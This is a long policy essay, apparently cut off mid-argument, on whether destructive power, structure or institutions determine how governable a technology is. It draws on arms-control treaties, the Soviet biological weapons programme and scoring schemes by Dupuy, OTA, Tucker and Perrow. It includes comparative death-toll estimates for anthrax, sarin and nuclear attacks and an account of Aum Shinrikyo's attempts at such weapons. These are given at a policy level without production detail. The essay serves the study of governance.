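# Whether destructive power or institutional control determines how governable a technology is

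## The question and the terms it depends on

Governments class nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together as weapons of mass destruction but police them differently. A state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons must open its civilian nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a standing international body. The ban on biological weapons places no such duty on its 189 member states (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*), and it still had no independent inspection body in November 2026 (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026).

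There are three explanations for why states govern some dangerous technologies more closely than others. The first is destructive power, the harm that one use of a technology can do. This harm can be measured per weapon, per attacker or in the worst case, which are different quantities. On this view, the prospect of catastrophe frightens even rivals into agreement. The second explanation is structural, and holds that the weapons rules can control are those that need a scarce material or take a form that an outsider can recognise. The third is institutions, meaning the lasting bodies, laws, treaties, norms and professional practices that shape what actors do. Supporters of this explanation add that control depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology and of the skill to use it.

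The nuclear and biological cases fit all three answers, so comparing them cannot settle the question alone. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, say only that biological weapons could rival nuclear ones "in some circumstances", and those who emphasize destructive power can cite that qualification. Those who emphasize structure can reply that a bomb needs nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and count, while pathogens can be grown. Those who emphasize institutions can point out that the IAEA and its safeguards already existed when states signed the nuclear treaty in 1968, whereas the diplomats who negotiated the biological ban a few years later had no comparable inspectorate.

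### What the three treaties require

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons divides its members into two groups. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 promise not to pass such weapons on. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards on the uranium, plutonium and similar material in all their peaceful nuclear work. In return, according to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, every member keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy and promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

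The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in an older edition of UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*). A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The convention has no monitoring arrangement. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) attributes this to a belief that germs were less effective on the battlefield than gas.

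The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their stockpiles and to destroy or convert the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military and industrial sites and monitors listed toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Any member can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another member. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the principle as any time, anywhere, with no right of refusal.

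Nonproliferation is the policy of keeping a technology from those who do not already have it. The standard example is the nuclear treaty, under which five recognised states keep their arsenals and the other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are stricter, banning the weapons for all members.

Verification means checking whether the parties keep an agreement, either through inspections, such as the IAEA's visits to reactors and enrichment plants, or through their own intelligence gathering. It can also help an honest party, which otherwise has no good way to prove its honesty. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings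 in August 1972, as the Americans were turning them into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, continued to tell Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme had never stopped, although Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials would have known better.

Verification is awkward because of dual use, meaning that the same technology has both civilian applications and military or otherwise harmful ones. Definitions differ on what makes something dual-use. The European Commission's definition, which Harris and colleagues quote, applies the term to goods, software and technology themselves, so an official can in principle draw up a list. A 2004 report of the US National Academy of Sciences defines dual use by purpose, since techniques that serve human betterment can also serve a bioterrorist. Researchers at the University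 of Maryland went further and included well-meant research that does harm by accident. The broader the definition, the more ordinary science falls under the rules. The drug industry illustrates the difficulty of verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, notes in its *Russia Biological Overview* that any country with a large pharmaceutical and biotechnology sector has equipment and expertise that it could turn to an offensive weapons programme.

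### Four meanings of "governable"

People who call a technology governable may have any of four things in mind:

- an agreement about it exists;
- the parties to the agreement comply;
- nobody suffers the harm that the agreement is meant to prevent;
- a state could restrict access to the technology if it chose to.

These are easy to confuse, and the history of the Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly that can go wrong.

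The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, when, according to Zilinskas, it was already violating the most important provisions. Some time between 1969 and 1971, its government had decided to set up a new and much larger weapons programme, which would use early genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than any found in nature. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a research organisation that the authorities passed off as civilian. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal.

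None of this affected the Soviet Union's standing as a member. It was in fact one of the three governments that kept the convention's official documents. It also held a veto in the Security Council, the body to which an aggrieved member was supposed to complain. An anthrax epidemic in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, just downwind of a military biological facility, made Western governments suspicious, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The real break came from a person. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain and described the system from the inside. (Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the defection to late October; Zilinskas puts it in March.)

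Kremlin papers that Hoffman obtained show that in January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed a very modest exchange of information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict every earlier claim that the country had no biological weapons, and the ministry backed down the following day. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. That summer the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart with talking points that still denied everything. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

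The evidence that the breach occurred is very strong. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it publicly in 1992, although senior Russian officials have since gone back to calling the programme defensive. The reasons for it are less clear. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who lacked the clearance to see how their superiors reached decisions, and Zilinskas has to reconstruct much of the motive. But the point about meaning depends only on the fact that one of the agreement's most powerful members ignored it for some seventeen years after it came into force in 1975.

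The convention may still have been useful, because preventing harm is also different from securing compliance. Trager argues that such bans matter even when states violate them. He observes that only Syria had recently claimed to possess biological weapons and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He infers that the weapons probably matter much less in world affairs than they would without the ban. He also concedes that nobody can be very certain what states would have built without the convention. This is a large concession, and I think anyone who measures governance by harms that did not occur has to make it.

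Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty in reverse. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and nine states have them today, whereas people in the early 1960s feared that dozens would. In the preface to the volume by Harris, Acton and Lin, Rosner calls it remarkable that there have been so few major violations of the nuclear treaty. But Harris and colleagues also say that deterrence, defence and the threat of reprisal have played a major role in preventing nuclear use. A state that holds back because it fears retaliation is not following a rule, so a decade without nuclear use may owe little to the treaty in force at the time.

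Even with inspectors, destroying declared chemical weapons does not stop a state from keeping or making undeclared ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and they have destroyed the stockpiles they declared. Yet in November 2026 the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain is not neutral, and it was still asking the OPCW to identify those responsible, but it also cited the 2018 nerve agent attack on British soil, which led to a woman's death.

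Controllability is how far someone could restrict access to a technology and its uses, given its physical and economic features, whether or not states have done so. For example, Trager suggests that large swarms of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, may need the resources of a large actor. That would give governments something to restrict, although the software is easy to copy. Some control may therefore have been possible, but by December 2021, after eight years of talks at the United Nations, governments had found almost no common ground on rules.

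Comparing technologies requires a single definition of governability, which is best understood as how far harmful use is limited by rules that the relevant actors actually follow. Neither a signed agreement nor an absence of attacks is enough to establish governability. The relevant actors need not be states. Most companies that make DNA to order voluntarily screen their customers and the sequences they request, but some do not, and Trager points out that a malicious buyer can go to those.

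Some technologies are even broader than biology and chemistry. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across most of an economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Restricting access to electricity to stop its harmful uses would affect nearly every home and factory. The three treaties offer no direct precedent for such a restriction, because each concerns a class of weapons and closely related materials or activities.

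### What depends on the answer

If destructive power determines which technologies states can govern, then governments can wait for the danger to become obvious, or work to make it obvious sooner, and expect agreement to follow. The early nuclear record partly supports this. Trager recounts that the bomb's destructive potential almost immediately prompted an attempt at international control, the American proposal that became known as the Baruch Plan. But the plan failed, and states did not sign the nonproliferation treaty until twenty-three years after the first bombs fell.

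If structure determines how governable a technology is, governing it looks more like engineering. Someone has to find an excludable input and build the controls around it. An excludable input is something the technology requires and whose holders can deny it to others, such as enriched uranium. Where no such input exists, more alarm will not help much. Inputs also do not stay scarce forever. Rosner gives the example of high-precision manufacturing, which was an early target of nuclear controls, and says a well-funded terrorist group could now afford a complete computer-aided workshop.

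If institutional control determines how governable a technology is, waiting is a serious mistake, because rules and inspectorates take years to build and the technology may spread in the meantime. Trager agrees, and wants standing international bodies with money and expertise to watch emerging technologies and propose rules before a crisis, partly because stopping a capability from spreading may be much easier than destroying it afterwards. Such a body would have to identify dangerous technologies early, while their uses are still unclear, and then persuade the states that lead in them to accept limits. Trager is rather pessimistic about persuading those states, writing that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

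## Ranking technologies by destructive power and by controllability

Testing whether destructive power predicts governability requires a way to compare how destructive technologies are. Analysts have used at least three measures: the lethality of a single weapon, the deaths from a standard attack, and the harm that one person or a small group could do. These measures rank the same weapons differently, and in one case the ranking depends on the weather.

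### Destructive power per weapon

In the early 1960s the military historian Trevor Dupuy wanted to know whether increasingly lethal weapons were changing the nature of combat. His research group, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, looked at the scores that other bodies gave to weapons and found them so poorly documented that it had to devise its own method, as the Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2018) recounts. Dupuy set out the result, the Theoretical Lethality Index, in the group's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army. It is the product of six numbers:

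*index = rate of fire × targets per strike × relative effect × range factor × accuracy × reliability*

Rate of fire is the number of strikes a weapon can deliver in an hour under ideal conditions. Targets per strike is the number of soldiers one strike can hit, assuming they stand in a mass with four square feet each. Relative effect is the likelihood that a hit puts a soldier out of action. Accuracy is the chance that a well-aimed strike hits, and reliability allows for misfires and duds. The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards. Dupuy admitted choosing the formula's constant "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". The Dupuy Institute's later summary, *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016), lists only five factors, leaving out relative effect.

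For a longbow, Dupuy assumed 100 arrows an hour, each of which could hit one man and had a 0.3 chance of disabling him. He added factors of 1.5 for its 250-yard range, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.95 for reliability. Multiplying these numbers gives a score of 34. A sword scores 20, an eighteenth-century flintlock 47, the American army's 1903 rifle 778 and a Second World War machine gun about 18,000. A 105 mm howitzer scores 644,000, because each shell bursts over an area that could hold 1,690 tightly packed men. For nuclear weapons, Dupuy divided the area of the blast by four square feet, leaving out heat, radiation and the means of delivery. A 20-kiloton bomb, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT, scores 48,550,000. A one-megaton bomb, fifty times as powerful, scores 661,500,000, or about 33 million times as much as a sword.

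This order is plausible, but the gaps depend heavily on the assumptions. Four square feet per soldier is about 2.7 million people per square kilometre, far more than any city holds, and that inflates the score of any weapon that bursts over an area. At 10,000 people per square kilometre, the 20-kiloton blast would cover about 180,000 people instead of 48 million. The machine gun's score would fall as well, since Dupuy effectively gave every bullet a target, but not necessarily in proportion. The gaps also depend on how the bomb is measured. If Dupuy had multiplied the score for a ton of TNT by the bomb's yield, the megaton weapon would have scored 100 billion. He treated the difference as "overkill", explosive force used on people and buildings that a smaller blast would have destroyed anyway.

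A high score also doesn't explain which weapons armies choose. Armies adopted the arquebus, an early gun, even though it scores 10, half as much as a sword and less than a third as much as a longbow. A Second World War fighter-bomber scores more than three times as much as Germany's V-2 ballistic missile, partly because Dupuy multiplied the aircraft's firepower by the square root of its speed, while the missile could strike only once. He warned that terrain, weather, morale and training all affect a weapon's results in battle, and that no purely theoretical analysis can give these factors precise values.

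The bigger problem for comparing technologies is that Dupuy's table contains no chemical or biological weapons. Adding them would be difficult because a cloud of gas or germs has no equivalent of a rate of fire, and the area it covers depends on the wind.

### Destructive power per attack

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science, compared nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). It considered a single aircraft releasing either 1,000 kilograms of sarin, a nerve agent, or 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over unprotected people. Using a model that accounted for wind and other conditions, it estimated the area in which at least half the people would receive a fatal dose. For nuclear bombs, it used the area in which the blast would level wooden or unreinforced brick houses. It multiplied each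 area by a density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre, so every estimate of deaths is a range. For example, a Hiroshima-sized bomb of 12.5 kilotons would level such houses across 7.8 square kilometres, which gives an estimate of 23,000 to 80,000 deaths.

| Attack | Sunny day, light breeze | Overcast, moderate wind | Clear, calm night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin, 1,000 kg | 300–700 | 400–800 | 3,000–8,000 |
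| Anthrax, 100 kg | 130,000–460,000 | 420,000–1,400,000 | 1,000,000–3,000,000 |
| Fission bomb, 12.5 kilotons | 23,000–80,000 | 23,000–80,000 | 23,000–80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1 megaton | 570,000–1,900,000 | 570,000–1,900,000 | 570,000–1,900,000 |

*Estimated deaths. OTA did not vary the figures for the bombs with the weather.*

Sarin ranks last in every column, and anthrax always ranks above the Hiroshima-sized bomb. The hydrogen bomb kills several times as many people as anthrax on a sunny day, but fewer on a calm night. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reprints only the overcast case, in which the two are roughly level, so someone who saw only that version wouldn't know how much the comparison depends on the weather.

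The ranking changes again when weapons are compared by weight. In the same overcast conditions, a kilogram of anthrax kills over ten thousand times as many people as a kilogram of sarin. OTA concluded that, pound for pound, biological weapons could in principle exceed the killing power of nuclear ones. It still called nuclear weapons the most massively destructive, because they destroy property as well as people and because people who are warned can protect themselves much more easily from germs or gas than from a nuclear attack. OTA thought chemical weapons would be less lethal than ordinary explosives against well-protected people.

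All these estimates assume an efficient attack on a defenceless population, and OTA called its own assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". Evidence from war exists mainly for chemical weapons. According to the military analyst Anthony Cordesman, whom OTA quotes, they caused less than 5 per cent of the more than one million casualties in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, but he also thought they had a critical effect on Iranian morale by late 1987. The casualty count was therefore a poor guide to their military importance, and it could be just as poor a guide to how much governments would want to ban them.

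### Destructive power per actor

A hydrogen bomb may be the most lethal weapon in an arsenal, but it is useless to a terrorist who cannot get one. Harris and colleagues point out that private companies and even individuals could do harm with biological or information technology, whereas nuclear technology has spread less widely. Part of this difference has a physical cause. A nuclear weapon does not explode at all without a critical mass, the minimum quantity of nuclear material that can sustain a chain reaction, and its builder has to bring that material together quickly and precisely. The lethality of chemical and biological weapons is roughly proportional to the amount released, as OTA notes, so someone who only partly succeeds can still kill people.

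The best evidence of what a private group can do with biological and chemical weapons comes from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker 2010) describes it as the only terrorist group to have moved fairly high up the learning curve. In the early 1990s it had a great deal of money and recruited biologists and chemists from Japanese universities. Its biological attacks injured nobody, because it had acquired a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax by mistake and failed to produce botulinum toxin. It also failed to make sarin by the ton, but the limited amounts it did make killed 19 people and injured hundreds more in two attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

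| Weapon | Dupuy's score per weapon | OTA's deaths per attack (calm night) | Deaths in Aum Shinrikyo's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1 megaton | 661,500,000 | 570,000–1,900,000 | Had none |
| Fission bomb* | 48,550,000 | 23,000–80,000 | Had none |
| Anthrax | No score | 1,000,000–3,000,000 | 0 |
| Sarin | No score | 3,000–8,000 | 19 |
| Machine gun, Second World War | 17,980 | Not compared | Not compared |

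*\*20 kilotons in Dupuy's index and 12.5 in OTA's comparison.*

The hydrogen bomb ranks first on Dupuy's index, and anthrax ranks first for an attack on a calm night. Sarin was the deadliest for the one private group that tried hard to build such weapons. One cult is weak evidence for a ranking, and a group with a dangerous strain might have killed far more people. Still, the cult's failure with biological weapons should make people more cautious about estimates of what is possible in principle. Two years before the subway attack, OTA had judged that biological agents for covert attacks would be relatively easy to produce and spread, although it was mainly considering governments. Tucker thinks terrorists are unlikely to carry out mass attacks with new chemical or biological techniques, because most groups lack the money and skill and prefer familiar weapons.

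Strategists sometimes judge destructive power by a threshold instead of a scale. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, the physicist Christopher Chyba (2020) asks whether a technology could do enough damage to provoke a nuclear response. He recognises that the answer formally depends on the policy of the state under attack. The Obama administration cited advanced biological weapons as one reason for not limiting its nuclear weapons to deterring nuclear attack, and the Trump administration's review of nuclear policy made a similar connection. By this test, a government can make a technology count as more destructive by changing its nuclear doctrine.

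Chyba also shows that the danger of a weapon depends on where a state puts it. Some missiles carry several warheads that can strike separate targets. If such a missile is in a silo, an enemy has a reason to strike first, since one or two warheads could destroy all those it carries. The same missile is less destabilising on a submarine that the enemy cannot find.

### What makes a technology hard to restrict

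*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a companion study by the Office of Technology Assessment, states that controlling the spread of these weapons depends on how hard they are to make and how easy it is to detect a programme. Neither factor concerns the number of people a weapon can kill. The study adds that steps that are easy, or that need only widely available equipment and knowledge, are poor candidates for control.

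Nuclear weapons rank high on both destructive power and controllability. Tucker explains that their enriched uranium and plutonium do not occur in nature, are difficult and expensive to produce, have few civilian uses and emit radiation that instruments can detect at a distance. According to OTA, the production of these materials also gives outsiders their best chance of discovering a secret programme. Part of this controllability comes from law, however. Under the safeguards of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an undeclared enrichment plant in a country that has promised not to build the bomb is probably evidence of a weapons programme, unless it serves another military purpose such as fuelling submarine reactors. Without the treaty, inspectors who found the same plant would know only that the country was enriching uranium.

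Even this advantage has limits. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence agencies missed an Iraqi effort to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, and Iraq later buried the equipment in the desert to hide it from UN inspectors. OTA also expected that laser enrichment, if it became practical, would require only small plants that would be hard to detect.

Chemical weapons are harder to restrict. In 1993 there were hundreds of times as many civilian chemical plants as nuclear facilities, and many chemical weapon ingredients are also used to make medicines and pesticides. Finding the agent or its full set of breakdown products would be strong evidence, but collecting the right samples requires considerable access to the site. OTA warned against relying on a single check, since a cheat could concentrate on defeating it, and preferred a combination of inspections, declarations and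 intelligence.

Biological weapons are the hardest to control. Harris (2019) observes in *Dual Use Threats* that measuring stored quantities achieves little, because a small seed stock can later become a large one. Most of the agents also exist in nature. OTA found no sign that clearly separates offensive research from vaccine work. It thought that tracking a programme would require spies, defectors and whistle-blowers, a view that Pasechnik's defection supports.

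Chyba also distinguishes weapons from enabling technologies, such as biotechnology or artificial intelligence, which have many military uses but are not themselves weapons. Rivals can watch the launches that test a missile defence system, but they may be able to see a government's progress in cyber weapons or AI only by spying. Chyba thinks any arms control that depends on verification is hard to apply to enabling technologies, and he regards formal arms control of biotechnology as fanciful because costs are falling so fast and the commercial rewards are so large. His argument depends on how visible and widespread a technology is, and it applies whether or not the technology is especially destructive.

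### Tucker's scores for fourteen technologies

Tucker went on to edit a book, *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), which turns features like these into scores. Michael Moodie, a former American arms control official, reviewed it in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. Tucker's contributors examined 14 new technologies in biology and chemistry and rated each as high, medium or low on two sets of parameters:

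- risk of misuse: how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do and how soon it might happen;
- governability: how mature the technology is, how many scientific disciplines it combines, whether it consists more of hardware or of information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread internationally.

Tucker thought that earlier assessments had focused too much on materials and equipment. Biological and chemical technologies increasingly depend on skills and information, which nobody can lock away. Moodie agrees and concludes that governments can only manage this kind of risk, whereas they could hope to eliminate a threat from particular materials.

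Only one technology, chemical microprocessing, scored high for both risk and governability. It uses miniature devices to control reactions precisely and produce fewer unwanted by-products. Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak recommended that policymakers deal with it first. Five others with a mix of high and medium scores came next: the synthesis of viral genomes, combinatorial chemistry (making and testing large numbers of compounds), psychoactive drugs, protein engineering, and the synthesis of peptides that regulate the body.

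The study's design made it likely that few dangerous technologies would be rated easy to control, so this result is weak evidence that few of them are. A technology that anyone can obtain scores high on accessibility, and therefore on risk. If it is easy to obtain because it has spread around the world, it also scores lower on governability. The selection of technologies matters too. In his 2010 report, the forerunner of the book, Tucker left out standard dual-use equipment on the grounds that governments already regulated it as far as they could. He kept only new technologies that would add to the destructive power already available. He may well have excluded technologies that are both dangerous and easy to regulate.

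Moodie admires the case studies but has several objections to the framework. The scores are subjective, and he asks whether another equally expert group would have reached the same ones. He accepts that the subject does not allow objective standards and that discussion within the team makes its judgements more reliable. But Tucker and Bansak wanted a new body, perhaps in the Executive Office of the President, to set priorities in this way, so a panel that scored differently could redirect money and regulation. Two panels could also agree on every score and still disagree about overall governability if one gave more weight to hardware and the other to international spread.

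Moodie also objects that Tucker assumed some people would want to misuse each technology. Tucker reasoned that judging intent, especially that of terrorists, would mean speculating about motives without evidence. Yet he also called intent crucial, and his book describes how Amiton, an insecticide, became a weapon only because people in government and industry worked to make it one. If misuse depends on such efforts, two technologies with identical scores could pose very different risks. Tucker's assumption is defensible for comparing technologies in the abstract, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding which one a government should worry about this year.

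The framework also offers little practical guidance. Tucker recommended packages combining binding law, professional guidelines and informal measures, but said little about how to choose among them. Moodie quotes the general advice that formal regulation is more likely to be cost-effective when a technology is more governable. He thinks this is correct but of little use to an official. He adds that people who want to misuse a technology will tend to work in countries with weak rules, so a good score in the United States may be a poor guide to the risk elsewhere.

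Waiting until a technology matures would make its score more reliable, but measures to govern it would then be less useful. Tucker held that misuse is hardest to predict when a technology is new, because uncertainty is greatest then. Moodie replies that assessment and regulation could have the most effect at this same stage, before the technology has settled into a particular form.

Tucker's "governability" is closer to controllability as defined earlier. His five parameters describe the technology and its distribution, not whether people follow any rules, so a technology could score high and remain entirely unregulated. The match is imperfect because international spread, one of the five, partly results from earlier policy. Effective export controls would leave a technology less widespread and therefore easier to govern on Tucker's scale.

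According to the security association ASIS, a later study by the US National Academies ranked threats from synthetic biology partly on similar grounds, including ease of use and the expertise and resources an attack would need. The study also considered how far a society could mitigate an attack. That criterion can change the ranking, since a weapon is less destructive if doctors have a good vaccine against it.

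### Perrow's chart and the cost of doing without

Tucker's scores for deliberate misuse do not cover accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow studied in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Extra safety devices offer only limited help, since designers can prepare only for failures they have imagined.

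Perrow ranked systems by catastrophic potential, which he judged largely by how many people an accident could kill and who they were. He ignored deaths among operators, counted more than a hundred deaths among passengers and other users as a catastrophe, and was most concerned about bystanders and future generations. Nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and accidents with genetically altered organisms ranked highest. Chemical plants and marine accidents ranked somewhat lower because they would normally kill hundreds of bystanders rather than thousands or millions.

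Perrow's chart sets catastrophic potential against the cost of alternatives, meaning how expensive it would be to replace a technology or do without it. He then divided technologies into those that society should abandon, restrict or tolerate. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and to restrict genetic engineering and some marine transport. He would tolerate chemical plants, aircraft and mines, among others, while improving them. In the book's closing passage, which CAIDA's *normal accidents* reproduces, the options are to abandon, redesign or regulate.

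Perrow admitted that his weighing of costs was "impressionistic". A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called his measure of catastrophe "essentially a body count" and complained that he left out the damage from ordinary pollution. Perrow suggested safe coal-fired plants as an alternative to nuclear power because they had no catastrophic potential, but counting deaths from polluted air would move coal a good deal higher in his ranking. The reviewer also found his economics superficial. Perrow accepted that abandoning nuclear power would cause serious economic disruption, but argued that this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area.

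The cost of alternatives is nevertheless a useful addition, since neither OTA's comparison nor Tucker's parameters include it. It is related to integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. A government may be physically able to restrict a technology but decline to do so because too many people depend on it. But Perrow used his chart to recommend which technologies societies should give up, not to predict which ones they would. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons, and the states that had them kept them.

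### Two separate axes

The three classes of weapon of mass destruction rank differently by destructive power than by controllability. In OTA's attack comparison, chemical weapons are far less lethal than nuclear and biological weapons, which have similar potential death tolls. Which of those two is deadlier depends on the weather and the size of the bomb. Nuclear weapons are the most controllable, followed by chemical and then biological weapons, so the two most lethal classes are at opposite ends of the controllability ranking.

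A technology's place on one scale therefore does not determine its place on the other. Three classes of weapon are too few to show that the scales are unrelated in general, and OTA's estimates date from 1993, when it still described the biotechnology industry as being in its infancy. But three classes are enough to rule out any simple rule that more destructive technologies are easier, or harder, to restrict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that anyone could make from ordinary materials. They would be as destructive as existing nuclear weapons but harder to control, because there would be no scarce ingredient to guard.

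Each scale is also limited. Dupuy's index cannot measure biological weapons, OTA's comparison assumes an attacker who makes no mistakes, and Tucker's scores depend on the panel. No one has put all these technologies on a common scale, and the choice of measure often determines the ranking. A writer can put biological weapons first by measuring deaths per kilogram, or nuclear weapons first by counting ruined buildings.

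Anyone who believes that destructive power makes technologies governable therefore needs to show that fear of catastrophe leads states to accept limits even when control is difficult, since they cannot assume that the most destructive technologies are also the easiest to restrict. The historian Theodore Ropp, writing in the same 1964 study as Dupuy, thought that politically justified fears of using any nuclear weapon had already kept armies from exploiting these weapons' full lethality, even on the battlefield.

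## The argument that destructive power decides how governable a technology is

People who think that destructive power decides how governable a technology is often run three separate arguments together:

- the motive argument: states have a stronger reason to accept control of a technology when its destruction is greater and easier to see;
- the bottleneck argument: the most destructive technologies need scarce materials and large plants, which someone can guard;
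- the vulnerability argument: if institutions do not change, a technology becomes less governable as it becomes more destructive and easier to use.

If two technologies are equally easy to make, the motive argument implies that states will govern the deadlier one better, while the vulnerability argument implies that they will govern it worse. Someone who switches between the two arguments can therefore explain any outcome after the fact.

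### Fear as a motive for control

The motive argument runs as follows:

1. Governments accept limits on a technology when the harm they expect to avoid outweighs the advantage they give up.
2. They expect more harm from a more destructive technology, especially once they have seen the destruction.
3. Greater destructive power does not raise the value of having the technology by as much.
4. So governments accept stricter limits on more destructive technologies.

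People who make this argument tend to leave out the third premise, which is the one that causes the most trouble.

*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) examines technologies alongside the agreements that followed them. Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes "kinetic" technologies, such as aircraft and nuclear weapons, from "non-kinetic" ones, such as the internet. Non-kinetic technologies are not visible in use and have military effects only through hardware or infrastructure.

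| Technology | Class | Agreements and bodies that Dumbacher lists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Kinetic | Non-Proliferation Treaty, bilateral arms control |
| Chemical compounds | Kinetic | Geneva Protocol, Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW |
| Biological compounds | Kinetic | Geneva Protocol, Biological Weapons Convention |
| Aviation | Kinetic | Chicago Convention, International Civil Aviation Organization |
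| Spaceflight | Kinetic | Outer Space Treaty, satellite registration |
| Autonomy | Kinetic | Political declaration on responsible military use of AI |
| Radio spectrum | Non-kinetic | Spectrum regulations, International Telecommunication Union |
| Internet | Non-kinetic | UN expert reports, confidence-building measures |
| Automation | Non-kinetic | None |

Dumbacher concludes that leaders have paid more attention to kinetic technologies and have sometimes agreed to binding treaties on them, but have cooperated only informally, if at all, on non-kinetic ones. She thinks leaders feel less urgency when a technology's harms are intangible and its uses ambiguous, particularly if controls would mean giving up a national advantage. Her main concern is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities. She classes it as non-kinetic, expects norms and loose cooperation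 rather than arms control, and asks why it should be an exception to this pattern.

The pattern is weaker than it looks. Autonomous weapons are kinetic but have only a political declaration. The radio spectrum, which is non-kinetic, has regulations and a standing international body founded in 1865, before any of the weapons treaties in the table. Agreements about a technology also do not always restrain its harmful use. The Chicago Convention helps keep civilian and military aviation apart, but it does not stop air forces from bombing cities.

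Chemical and biological weapons are an even bigger problem for the motive argument. Chemical weapons have an inspectorate and biological weapons do not, although the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates make anthrax far deadlier than sarin. If fear of mass death were the main influence on governments, we would expect them to have set up inspections for biological weapons first.

Dumbacher does not claim that death tolls alone explain the pattern. She points out that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that other states can observe. A nuclear test is terrifying and easy to detect, so it is impossible to tell from her cases whether states agreed to controls because they were afraid or because they could check compliance. Her prediction about AI has the same problem. A disaster could lead to stronger rules if they are weak because the harm seems remote, but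 it might not if they are weak because outsiders cannot see what a developer is doing.

### Uranium as a bottleneck

The best historical statement of the bottleneck argument comes from the months after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy because the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", there was no adequate military defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly of it. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five consultants to work out what control would involve. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

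Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, set out what historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Their argument was roughly this:

1. Nobody can make an atomic bomb without uranium.
2. Rich deposits of uranium occur in only a few places, and turning the metal into an explosive takes a vast industrial effort.
3. An authority that owned the mines and the plants could therefore deny the material to everyone else and quickly recognise unauthorised work.
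4. So atomic weapons are controllable.

The first premise rests on physics. A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Only the heaviest atoms split easily enough, and uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural substance that can keep the reaction going. Thorium is slightly more common and can also yield an explosive, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start with. The consultants proposed controlling thorium too, in case some uranium evaded the controls.

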